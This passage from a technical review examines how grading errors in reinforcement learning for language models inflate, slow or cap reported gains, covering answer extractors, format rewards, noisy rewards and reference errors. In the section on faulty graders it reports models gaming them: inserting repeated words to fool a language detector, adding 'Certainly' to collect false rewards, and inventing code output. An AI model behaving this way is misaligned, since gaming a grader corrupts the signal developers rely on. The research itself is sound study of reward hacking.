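The update pushes down each of the three correct answers in the rejected form with the same weight as each of the five wrong ones. As in the example with [2, 5), reasoning that all the correct responses share still gains overall, but with a total weight of 2.5 instead of 5.

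Suppose a model is right half the time and writes 40% of its correct answers in the accepted form, so it scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Learning to use the accepted form every time would raise its score to 0.5 without any improvement in its mathematics, while learning to solve every question without changing how it writes answers would raise it only to 0.4. Form is probably also quicker to learn, because the same habit helps earn the reward on every question and updates from different questions all push the model toward it, while the mathematics varies from question to question.

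### Strict and lenient scores

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects by grading the same responses in different ways. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, with a reward that required the correct number inside answer tags or a box. Strict accuracy applies the same requirement, while lenient accuracy grades the last number in the response if there is no box or tag. The tag rate is the share of responses in the required format, whether or not the answer is correct.

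| | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short run, before | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Short run, after | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Longer run, before | 5.0% | 30.0% | 10.8% |
| Longer run, after | 40.8% | 40.8% | 98.3% |

In the short training run, strict accuracy more than tripled while lenient accuracy rose by only 3.3 points. On one GSM8K question, the untrained model reached the correct answer, 7, but left out the tags. The trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and included the tags. The format also carried over to MATH-500, where training on GSM8K raised strict accuracy by 13 points and lenient accuracy by 3.

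The longer run improved lenient accuracy by 10.8 points, which suggests that the model also got better at finding answers. However, the percentages are consistent with a test of 120 questions, in which case the gain is only about 13 more correct answers.

Strict accuracy is roughly lenient accuracy times the tag rate, as in the example above, so its increase cannot be divided uniquely between the two. If only the tag rate had changed in the longer run, strict accuracy would have reached about 0.300 × 0.983, or 29.5%. If only lenient accuracy had changed, strict accuracy would have stayed at about 0.408 × 0.108, or 4.4%. The improvement in mathematics adds about 11 points to strict accuracy once the model has learned the format, but almost nothing before then.

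Du and colleagues also examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. Training most strengthened the features that responded to arithmetic operators, LaTeX delimiters and breaks between steps. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps. When the researchers added these features to the untrained model's activity, strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the short run's result.

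In one heavily trained run, the average response to training questions shrank from 205 tokens to 9, little more than an answer in tags, while the reward stayed high. The model still wrote solutions of normal length on GSM8K and MATH-500.

### Gains that depend on the extractor

A model that learns to box its answers in mathematics may also box them in other subjects, and its scores there will then rise if the grading relies on finding a box. Lyu measured how much of this kind of improvement comes from format. The study used seven pairs of released models. Each pair consisted of a public base model and a model that developers had trained from it by RLVR, with no supervised fine-tuning in between. Every model answered up to 500 questions from each of eight benchmarks, under one prompt that asked for a boxed answer and one that did not.

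Lyu then ran answer extractors copied from public code and one fixed extractor on the same responses. The fixed extractor applies the same rules to both models and accepts an answer in a box, after a phrase such as "the answer is", or alone on a line. The format gain is the part of the reported improvement that disappears under the fixed extractor.

Qwen2.5-7B ended one response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the version trained from it put B in a box. Both answers were right, but only the second counts as correct under an extractor that reads only boxes. On 500 school science questions from ARC-Challenge, the measured gain from training is 30.6 points with that extractor and 9.8 with the fixed one, so 20.8 points of the larger gain come from the change in format.

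The main result covers ARC-Challenge, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics. Lyu pooled the 46 comparisons, from four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, in which a public extractor showed a clear gain and the fixed extractor could parse enough of both models' answers. The average gain was 22.5 points under the public extractors and 4.0 under the fixed one, so 82% of the reported gain was a change of format (95% confidence interval 77% to 87%).

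The base models usually stated their answers in ordinary text. Among responses with a readable answer, 26.6% of responses from the base models contained a box, compared with 58.3% of responses from the trained models. Asking for a box reduced the format share only from 86% to 79%, because the trained models followed that instruction more often than the base models did.

The result could be an artifact of the rules Lyu wrote for the fixed extractor. As a check, two language models read 2,720 of the responses without being shown the correct answers or which model had written each response, and a third settled their disagreements. By their readings, 77% of the gain was format gain, compared with 82% by the extractor. They agreed with the extractor on 98.6% of the responses in which it had found an answer. They also found answers it had missed, and these were correct more often for the trained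 models, which explains the lower share. The sample is too small to establish a difference between the two percentages.

The measured gain depends heavily on the choice of public extractor. On the ARC-Challenge responses above, Qwen2.5-Math's extractor, which also looks for letters in the text, gives a gain of only 1.0 point. OpenAI's simple-evals extractor looks for an "Answer:" line and gives a loss of 1.8 points. Across all combinations of pair, benchmark and prompt, the highest and lowest measured gains differ by a median of 15 points.

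The result was quite different in mathematics, where 96% to 97% of the readable responses on MATH-500 and GSM8K contained a box both before and after training. In the comparisons where scores clearly improved, the average gain was 9.7 points with the box-only extractors and 9.6 with the fixed extractor, so almost none of the improvement came from format. The untrained model in Du and colleagues' short run had much more to gain from learning the format, because it used the required tags in only 9.2% of its responses.

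A larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and the model that DAPO's developers trained from it, was also an exception. Only 2.1% of its reported gain outside mathematics was format gain, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The base model already boxed its answers in 99.2% of responses when asked to, compared with 42.2% for the base models of the four smaller pairs. The trained model seldom used a box unless asked. Before generating the responses, Lyu had declared that a share below 40% would limit the main result to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. However, this pair's training recipe also differs from the others', so size may not explain the low share.

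The 82% is not an estimate of how much published results overstate the gains, because Lyu chose the prompts and applied some extractors to benchmarks that the extractors' own repositories do not use them for. All four pairs also come from related releases by one group. In a pilot with another prompt, the share for one pair on MMLU was 31%, compared with 86% and 88% in the main study. Published results can still have the same problem. Lyu examined 18 releases that reported 17 sets of multiple-choice results outside mathematics, and at least 13 of those sets depended on extracting answers from generated text.

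### Rewarding format alone

Another way to study the effect of format is to train a model with a reward that ignores correctness. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a reward of 1 for any response with something in a box. They compared this with several other rewards:

| What earns a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
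| The most common of 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any non-empty box | 13.8 |

The format reward produced nearly half the gain of the correct reward, but this does not show that format accounts for half of an ordinary run's improvement, because the coin-toss reward produced a larger gain without favouring boxes. The rewards also changed how the model solved problems. Before training, it wrote Python code in about 65% of its responses, although it could not run the code. After training with any of the incorrect or uninformative rewards, that share was about 90% or higher. The untrained model was right in 60.9% of its responses with code and 28.0% of those without, so a shift towards code could have raised accuracy by itself.

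When the researchers set the coin's chance of a reward to zero, the model did not change, as expected when every group is a zero-reward group. At other settings, the rewards differ within a group, so individual updates are not zero, even though the rewards contain no information about the answers. In the revised paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's limit on each update, which in their analysis favours behaviour already common in the model.

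Other researchers disagree about the cause. Gupta and Joshi describe evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes much of the apparent gain to the prompt template. The base model scored poorly with an unfamiliar template, and training largely restored the accuracy it had without one. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that random rewards can help even if the model has not seen the test. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes that random rewards can make useful behaviour more readily available if the starting model can already produce it.

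Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, mostly improved little or got worse under the uninformative rewards. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the correct reward had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions were newer than the model. The other rewards changed its accuracy there by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Correct grading therefore taught this model something the other rewards did not, a difference that was largely hidden on the older benchmark.

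Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single question, repeated to fill each batch. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 questions. They say that much of the improvement from some examples, and from the full set, may come from correcting the format of the model's answers. Lyu reports that rewarding format alone recovered most of the gain from one example.

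Their results also contain evidence that the model learned more than format. When it was trained on that question, training accuracy levelled off before step 100, but average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. When it was trained on a different question, about wind pressure on a sail, average accuracy rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540, again after training accuracy had levelled off. By then, the model was already putting the answer to its training question where the grader could find it. Its format on other questions could still have been improving, so the evidence would be stronger with a count of how many test answers the grader could read at each stage.

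The sail question also shows how closely a model can adapt to a reference answer. The answer requires the cube root of 2048, which is about 12.70, but the stored reference is 12.8. Before training, the model gave 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of its responses and 12.8 in only 6.3%. To earn the reward consistently, it had to learn the less accurate value. Training on this question still raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 by about 30 points or more.

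### Rewards and penalties for format

An exact-match reward favours the accepted format, as the +2 in the first example shows. The model learns the format without a separate reward, as long as some of its correct answers are in the right place. A separate format reward is most useful when none of them are. If a model solves many questions but never uses the required tags, every group receives zero reward, so the model cannot learn to use them. A small reward for the tags lets it start learning.

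The same reward can also push the model away from correct solutions. TorchRL's grader gives 0.1 to a wrong answer in tags but 0 to any response without them. Suppose it grades eight responses, of which three are correct but untagged, two are wrong but tagged, and three are wrong and untagged. The two tagged wrong answers get an advantage of +1.73, and the other six responses, including all the correct ones, get −0.58.

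If one of the three correct responses also has tags, its reward of 1 is much larger than the other rewards in the group. That response gets +2.62, the tagged wrong answers get −0.15, and the untagged responses get −0.46. A small format reward therefore matters most before the model starts to earn the main reward, and much less afterwards.

A large format reward influences training for longer than a small one. DeepSeek-R1-Zero weighted accuracy and format equally, so a wrong answer with the proper tags around its reasoning could earn as much as a correct answer without them. Penalizing bad format has the same effect as rewarding good format if the gap in reward between good and bad format is the same, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

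This mechanism is one possible explanation for the concern, raised in *Reasoning Curriculum*, that format rewards hinder exploration. A base model that has seen little LaTeX may find correct solutions without using the required format, and a strict format rule makes those solutions less likely before the model can build on them. The risk should be greater for models that seldom use the required format than for Qwen's mathematical models, which already box most of their answers. Developers can reduce the risk by asking for the format in the prompt, showing the model a few examples, or having the grader read answers in more than one place.

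### Better form or better reasoning

Few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt, can show a model the expected format without training it. In Du and colleagues' comparison, worked examples raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost matching the trained model's 76.0%. On MATH-500, a harder benchmark, they raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, only about a third of the gain from training, which brought accuracy to 61.4%. The examples may also have helped the base model to reason, so these results do not isolate the effect of format.

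The researchers also examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved every one at least once in 64 attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt. Training made correct solutions to these problems more likely, but the base model could already solve them sometimes. This still helps anyone who asks the model only once. GSM8K consists of easy word problems, so this test cannot show whether training extends what a model can do on hard ones.

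The claim that reinforcement learning mostly teaches format fits short runs on models that rarely use the required format, as well as the gains outside mathematics that Lyu found in 7-billion-parameter models. It does not explain the gains on MATH-500 and GSM8K in the same study, where the models already boxed their answers. Before training, a developer can get a good idea of which case applies by checking how many of the base model's correct answers the grader fails to parse.

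### Comparing a model before and after training

Weak baselines can make almost any training look effective. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the base-model scores in seven reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official figures. Lyu notes that most of the papers' scores were lower, partly because of answer format and parsing. Chandak and colleagues argue that a trained model should at least beat the base model with few-shot prompting, which requires no training. Changing the prompt alone can raise the baseline considerably. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a prompt unrelated to the task raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt.

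A fair comparison requires grading both models with the same grader, but this is not enough if the grader recognises one model's answers more easily than the other's. Researchers should grade the stored responses again with a second program that looks for answers in other places and recognises other forms. The Qwen3-8B model trained to write shorter solutions gained 66 points on MATH-500 under DAPO's grader but lost 3 under Math-Verify. Lyu also recommends naming the extractor used for every result and reporting how often it finds an answer in the base model's responses.

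The share of responses in which the extractor finds an answer is worth reporting for the trained model too. In a small pilot with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy measured with Lyu's fixed extractor fell by 19 points after training, but the extractor found an answer in far fewer of the trained model's responses. Where it found one, the trained model was right slightly more often than the base model.

Exact match can also hide an improvement. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) trained a model to answer factual questions, using another model's judgements as the reward. The exact-match score barely changed, from 32.5% to 32.2%, while the share of answers that a language model graded as correct rose from 37.0% to 52.1%. The trained model had started to add details, such as "Dr. Socrates (1935)" where the reference was "Dr. Socrates". When two graders disagree this much, someone has to read a sample of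 responses from before and after training to see which grader is right.

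## Whether false negatives slow learning or lower its end point

A grader that rejects some correct answers leaves the model with fewer useful groups and steers it towards certain notations. If this only slows learning, a developer can compensate by training longer. If it also lowers the accuracy at which training levels off, the developer has to repair the grader or the data.

### The argument that errors only cost time

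Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that errors usually cost only time. Their theory follows one question through training. Let f be the grader's false negative rate on that question and h its false positive rate. A correct response then earns an average reward of 1 − f, and a wrong response earns h. The difference between the two is Youden's index:

J = 1 − f − h

J is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones.

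GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the average advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ. Let w be the probability that the model's response is wrong. If groups are large and updates are small, w changes at the rate

dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · w²(1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The sign of J therefore decides the outcome. If J is above 0, w falls to 0 and the model learns the question. If J is 0, w stays where it is. If J is below 0, w rises to 1. Errors that leave J positive change only the speed, and Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed.

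Solving the equation shows that the delay is very uneven. The table compares a perfect grader with one that rejects half of the correct answers at random and accepts no wrong ones. Times are in units of 1/η.

| Rise in accuracy | Perfect grader | Half of correct answers rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | 5.3 | 8.2 | 1.5 |
| 50% to 90% | 5.3 | 12.8 | 2.4 |
| 90% to 99% | 14.4 | 94.8 | 6.6 |

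When a model is nearly always right, a perfect grader gives almost every response the same reward, so σ is small and dividing by it magnifies the few differences that remain. Random false negatives keep σ large, which weakens this magnification, and progress becomes very slow. A run with a fixed budget can therefore end with a gap that looks permanent, even if the theory is exactly right.

The theory also predicts how the mix of correct responses changes. Rad and colleagues sort responses into modes, meaning recurring ways of solving a question. Let yᵢ be the share of correct responses that use mode i. While J is positive, a mode gains share if yᵢ is larger than the sum of all the squared shares, and loses share if yᵢ is smaller. With shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the sum is 0.38, so the most common mode grows and the other two shrink. Eventually, the mode that was most common at the start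 accounts for all correct responses.

To test the theory, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, using groups of eight and flipping the verdicts of the unit tests at random. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. After 1,410 steps, the averages over five runs were:

| J | False negative rate | False positive rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
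| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2% |

The change of direction near J = 0 is striking. The equation also correctly ranks the two runs with J = 0.3. At an accuracy of 12.8%, it predicts learning at 52% of the normal speed with only false negatives and 23% with only false positives. The measured gains were 40% and 23%, respectively, of the gain with perfect grading. The check is rough because the equation applies to single questions, while the accuracy is an average over many.

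The experiment does not show whether the runs would reach the same end point. All of them stopped after the same number of steps, when the noisy ones were still behind, and Rad and colleagues take no position on where the curves would have ended.

### Where the premises fail

The theory needs the grader to accept correct answers at least occasionally. On a question where it never recognises the model's notation and makes no other errors, f is 1 and h is 0, so

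J = 1 − 1 − 0 = 0.

The theory therefore predicts that the model will learn nothing from that question, however long training lasts. If the grader also accepts a wrong answer, J is negative and training on the question makes the model worse at it.

Average J can be high even when there are such questions. The grader described earlier, which rejects every correct answer on one question in ten, has an average J of 0.9, but the equation predicts normal learning on 90% of the questions and none on the other 10%.

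A similar barrier exists with a perfect grader. If the model never produces a correct response, w is 1 and the right-hand side of the equation is 0. Rad and colleagues conclude that RLVR can only strengthen solutions the model already samples.

The equation also assumes groups so large that they are always mixed. Let q be the measured pass rate. In very large groups, the multiplier on the update to a hard question is about √q, so random false negatives multiply the speed of learning by √(1 − f). In small groups, most visits to the question give no update. The chance that a group contains an accepted response is roughly proportional to q, so the speed is multiplied by 1 − f instead. With f = 0.9, learning runs at 32% of its normal speed in very large groups and 10% in small ones. Small groups alone still do not change the end point, because a mixed group will eventually turn up if q is above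 0, but the run may end well before that happens.

A penalty for drifting from the reference copy of the model does change the end point, even in the theory. The reward pushes w down while the penalty pulls it back towards the reference copy's value, w₀, and training settles where the two balance:

ln(w/(1 − w)) = ln(w₀/(1 − w₀)) − k · J · w(1 − w)/σ

Here k is the strength of the reward relative to the penalty. If k = 10 and the reference copy is right 10% of the time, accuracy settles at about 83% with a perfect grader. If the grader rejects half of the correct answers at random, accuracy settles at about 60%, and more training does not raise it. Rad and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their experiment, so their results do not show this effect.

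The most doubtful assumption for exact-match grading is that the grader rejects correct responses at random. An exact-match grader that rejects 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3 will reject it every time. Its errors therefore depend on what the model writes, which changes during training.

### Errors that a model can learn to avoid or exploit

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied errors of this kind in a task where they could check every answer perfectly. The models had to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO for 500 steps, sampling four responses to each of 64 new problems per step. They chose the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached 90% with correct grading. They then added errors to the grader and tracked the rewards it gave and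 the models' true accuracy.

One faulty grader rejected every correct response that contained the LaTeX marker `\[`, which opens a displayed formula. Models trained with correct grading often used this marker. Models trained with the faulty grader first learned to leave it out, then improved at arithmetic, and ended close to the accuracy reached with correct grading. Random errors, at rates of 20% and 50%, also delayed learning but had little effect on the final result.

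A more extreme grader rejected every response that a language detector classified as English. Its false negative rate began close to 1 but fell quickly as the models adapted. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo kept writing in English but inserted repeated words that made the detector misclassify its responses. The delay was longer than with the LaTeX marker, but both models went on to improve at the task. Even a very high false negative rate can therefore be temporary if the grader accepts some correct responses and the model can learn to write more like them.

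False positives had worse effects, which depended on what triggered them:

| What the grader wrongly accepted | What the model learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers within a set relative error | To give approximate answers | Plateau |
| Any response containing "Certainly" | To add the word to mostly sound arithmetic | Plateau |
| Any response containing "python" | To write code and invent its output | Collapse to almost zero |

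With the relative tolerance, the grader was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Almost all groups then had uniform rewards, which left the model little to learn from. With "python", the model wrote a program for the example above, could not run it, and reported −33.054 instead of 79.637.

To explain why one word caused a plateau and the other a collapse, Egashira and colleagues averaged the advantages that a perfect grader would have given to responses containing each trigger. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Common phrases led to collapse if their average was negative, because rewarding them also rewarded bad arithmetic, and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare phrases with a negative average tended to disappear before they could do harm.

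The grader's initial error rate poorly predicted the final result. When the researchers kept only one side of the tolerance, so that the grader accepted answers slightly too high but not too low, or the reverse, it made fewer mistakes at the start. But the models ended up worse, especially OLMo, probably because the rewards pushed their answers in one direction.

When the perfect grader was used on one step in ten, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing a collapse required using it on half of the steps.

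These experiments support the claim that false negatives only slow learning, at least when the model can avoid them. A marker such as `\[` is unrelated to the arithmetic, and the model can avoid rejection on every problem by leaving it out. Egashira and colleagues note, however, that if a grader rejects every response in some domain, training on that domain can at best plateau.

### Random errors in practice

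Several studies have flipped rewards at random and found surprisingly little damage. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, reported that models could tolerate having up to 40% of rewards flipped. If correct and wrong answers are equally likely to be flipped, J is still 0.2 at that rate, so the theory predicts slow learning rather than failure.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems. In their main experiment, they reversed the test results for whole groups at random. At reversal rates up to 20%, the average score late in training was within 1 percentage point of the 89.0% reached with correct grading. It was 2 points lower at 30%, and substantially lower at 40% and above. These estimates are imprecise because there were only 90 validation problems. At a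 20% reversal rate, the 95% confidence interval for the difference from correct grading ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Reversing the results of a whole group is a mild error because it changes the sign of every advantage but keeps their relative sizes, so later correct grading of the same question can undo it. When the researchers instead reversed the results of 10% of individual responses, the final score was 86.3%, compared with 88.3% for whole groups at the same rate. Only two runs used individual reversals, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

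Plesner and colleagues also work out what happens when false negatives and false positives strike whole groups at separate rates, f and h. The advantages stay as they were with probability (1 − f)(1 − h), change sign with probability fh, and vanish otherwise. Their average is therefore

(1 − f)(1 − h) − fh = 1 − f − h = J

times the correct advantages. With false negatives only, the model simply loses a share f of its visits to each question. At f = 0.5, every question still gives a signal on about half of its visits, unlike with a grader that permanently rejects all correct answers to half of the questions.

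The study does not cover such permanent blind spots or mathematics. A small test on multiple-choice science questions gave scores of 60.0% with correct grading, 60.4% with 5% of groups reversed and 60.3% with 30% reversed. Each figure is the best score from a single run, so the test shows little except that learning was still possible.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) found, less encouragingly, that sampling more responses per question did not make up for random errors added to the rewards. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters trained on GSM8K, the gap in accuracy remained, and each increase in computing helped much less than the one before. This is good evidence that larger groups cannot replace a better grader, but weaker evidence against Rad and colleagues' theory that more training steps will close the gap. Larger groups are more likely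 to be mixed, but increasing their size helps little once nearly every group is mixed.

The GSM8K experiments also showed that false negatives did more harm than false positives, the opposite of the result with Python programs. The theory may explain both results. In the equation, a given rate of false negatives slows learning at 20% accuracy exactly as much as the same rate of false positives does at 80%. False negatives should therefore do more harm than false positives once a model is right more than half the time. The Python model was right on only about one problem in eight, while models of this kind can score much higher on GSM8K.

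How well a model learns from poor rewards also depends on its earlier training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* compared Qwen models that had been trained on a great deal of mathematics with Llama models that had not. Further pretraining on mathematical text made Llama respond to reinforcement learning more like Qwen. Results from one model family may therefore not apply to another.

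### Questions with a wrong reference answer

A wrong reference answer causes the same grading error every time the question comes up in training. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two cases. If the model never gives the wrong reference answer, the grader rejects every response and J is 0. If the model sometimes gives it, the grader rewards the mistake and J is negative.

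The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 of DAPO's questions after replacing some of the reference answers. In one set of runs, the replacements were strings the model was very unlikely to write, and in another, they were wrong answers the model had just given. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, on which the untrained model scored 24.8%.

| References replaced | Strings the model does not write | Wrong answers the model gives |
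|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

The middle column is the closest available test of questions on which the model can never earn a reward. Such questions never give the model a misleading signal, but accuracy still fell by more than 8 points as their share rose from 10% to 50%. Above 50%, accuracy hardly changed, even when only 80 usable questions were left. Much of the remaining gain may come from what the model can learn from a few questions, such as the answer format.

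More data made up for part of the loss. With 4,000 questions and half of the references replaced by unusable strings, accuracy was 40.5% instead of 36.1%. That is still below the 44.5% in the first row, even though the larger set had 2,000 usable questions and the smaller one only 720. So the number of usable questions does not explain the whole difference, though some of it may be chance variation between runs.

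Questions with wrong references can also benefit from training on the others. Early in training, the model's most common answer became more accurate at a similar pace on both kinds of question, but later the questions with wrong references fell behind. Yang and colleagues attribute the early gain to the parameters that all questions share, which the single-question theory leaves out. They used this gain to repair the data during training. When the model's most common answer to a question stayed the same and became more frequent, they replaced the stored reference with that answer. With half of the references unusable, this raised accuracy from 36.1% to 44.9%, so the model could learn much more than the original references had allowed.

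In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B entirely on wrong references, after removing those that turned out to be correct. The model ended 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 and 10.0 points lower on the AIME than one trained on correct references. It did about as well as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The researchers stopped after three passes through the data because they saw no further improvement, so this is better evidence of a lower end point than a comparison at an arbitrary step.

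The wrong references came from the model's own mistakes, and training on them earned an average reward 149% higher than training on correct references because the model easily repeated errors it already tended to make. Random whole numbers as references did even more damage, leaving accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. A likely reason is that chance matches were rare but had a large effect, since a single accepted response in the study's groups of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87.

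Smaller shares of wrong references did less damage, and the loss was 1.5 points when 10% were wrong. Zhu and Kang found no harmless level. These results mostly concern graders that both reject correct answers and accept wrong ones, so they do not measure the effect of false negatives alone.

### A theorem about step size

*TinyV* offers a proof that false negatives slow learning. It compares a run with true rewards to one whose grader rejects some correct answers. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to track how far the model moves from its previous version at each step. According to the theorem, the run with true rewards always moves further.

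The proof relies on a lemma that the success rate is always higher with true rewards, and on an assumption that this rate rises at every step. The paper also assumes that the rate never doubles in one step, and it treats a larger movement as a sign of better learning.

But a larger update is not always an improvement, because it can reinforce a mistake. False negatives can also make updates larger by turning all-correct groups into mixed ones. In the earlier example of a question with a true pass rate of 0.95, rejecting 10% of the correct answers raises the average multiplier on the update from about 0.12 to 0.27.

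The theorem covers every step, which is hard to reconcile with the delayed curves that Egashira and colleagues observed. Late in training, a model with a perfect grader has nearly stopped improving while the delayed one is still catching up, so one would expect the delayed model to improve more per step. The theorem also compares only single steps, so it does not establish where either run ends. The measurements in *TinyV* are stronger evidence, and they include a final gap between runs using its rule-based and combined graders.

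### Corrections for known error rates

If a developer knows how often the grader errs, it may seem possible to correct the rewards by calculation. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two such methods. Their backward correction replaces the observed reward r with one that is right on average:

corrected reward = (r − h)/J

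The correction changes the average reward for a correct response from 1 − f to (1 − f − h)/J = 1, and for a wrong response from h to 0. With f = 0.5 and h = 0, for example, an accepted response gets 2 and a rejected one gets 0, so correct responses average 1 even though half of them are rejected.

In standard GRPO, however, this correction has no effect if the same rates apply to the whole group. Subtracting the group's mean reward cancels the subtraction of h from every reward, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the division by a positive J. If the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the correction multiplies the update by 1/J, which fits Egashira and colleagues' description of it as effectively a change in learning rate.

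The forward correction leaves the rewards unchanged and multiplies each response's score vector by f if the response is accepted and by −(1 − f) if it is rejected. The average weight is then (1 − f)f − f(1 − f) = 0 for a correct response and hf − (1 − h)(1 − f) = −J for a wrong one. On average, the update therefore pushes down only the wrong responses, and the developer needs to know only f to set the weights.

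Neither correction can extract a useful learning signal from a group in which every response receives zero reward. Both calculate a response's new value from its reward, so equal rewards stay equal, and subtracting the mean still leaves every advantage at zero. If the algorithm does not subtract the mean, the forward correction gives every response the same negative weight, including any correct ones. If the grader rejects every response each time the problem is sampled, the resulting updates average to zero, as the contribution of any fixed baseline does. No formula applied only to identical rewards can distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones.

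As an example of a false negative, Cai and colleagues describe a grader that rejects 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3. This rejection would recur every time, so it fits their model of random errors poorly.

Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction, using the true error rates, on data in which half of the references were wrong, and it did not consistently beat ordinary GRPO. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2026), which also models errors as random flips, reports gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics. Its rewards came from a learned reward model, whose errors may be closer to random than those of a rule-based grader.

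### Rejections a model can escape

These results may be compatible if we distinguish rejections a model can avoid by changing how it writes its answers from those it cannot avoid. This is an inference from the studies above, none of which tests it directly on a real mathematics grader.

Suppose a model writes a correct answer in the accepted form 2% of the time and in a rejected form 28% of the time. The grader makes no errors if the target is narrowed to correct answers in the accepted form, so the equation for a perfect grader applies. It predicts that raising the share of these answers from 2% to 90% takes about 2.7 times as long as going from 30% to 90%, which would be the task if both forms were accepted. The end point is the same. The accepted form becomes dominant even though it began as the rarer one, whereas under random errors the most common form would have become dominant. If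 the model never writes the accepted form, the equation predicts no progress.

A model can learn to avoid false negatives most easily when one formatting habit works on every question, as with the missing `\[`. This is harder when the reference answers are inconsistent. If some are intervals and others are inequalities, and the grader cannot convert between them, learning to write intervals fixes some rejections and causes others. Better formatting cannot make up for a wrong or incomplete reference, because the grader then rewards only a wrong answer or only one of several correct ones.

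The distinction between slower learning and a lower end point is somewhat blurred because a model uses the same parameters for every question. A model that never writes intervals on one question may learn to do so on others and carry the habit over to the first, where it can then earn a reward. It can therefore learn to avoid some rejections that looked permanent at the start of training.

Real training sets seem to contain both kinds. False negatives remained common throughout training in the runs that *TinyV* examined, whereas the error rate in the arithmetic experiments fell as soon as the models began writing answers in an accepted form.

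A developer can check whether false negatives are slowing learning or lowering its end point by regrading rejected responses at intervals and tracking each question's false negative rate. If the rate falls as the model's notation changes, longer training may be enough. If it stays near 1 on the same questions, more training on them will be mostly wasted, and their reference answers or the matching rules need to be fixed.

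## Reducing false negatives, and what looser graders let through

A developer whose grader rejects too many correct answers can start by changing the questions, without loosening the grader. A looser option is to have a language model review the answers that the rules reject, and the loosest is to have a language model do all the grading.

### Rewriting the questions

*DAPO* avoided most parsing problems by giving every question an integer answer. If the original answer has the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asks for a + b + c, a format taken from the AIME. An answer of (1 + √5)/2 becomes 8. A language model rewrites the questions in four steps, identifying the form of the answer, restating the question, solving the new version and giving the integer. The dataset has about 17,000 questions, and *DAPO* reports that the rewrites were satisfactory in most cases.

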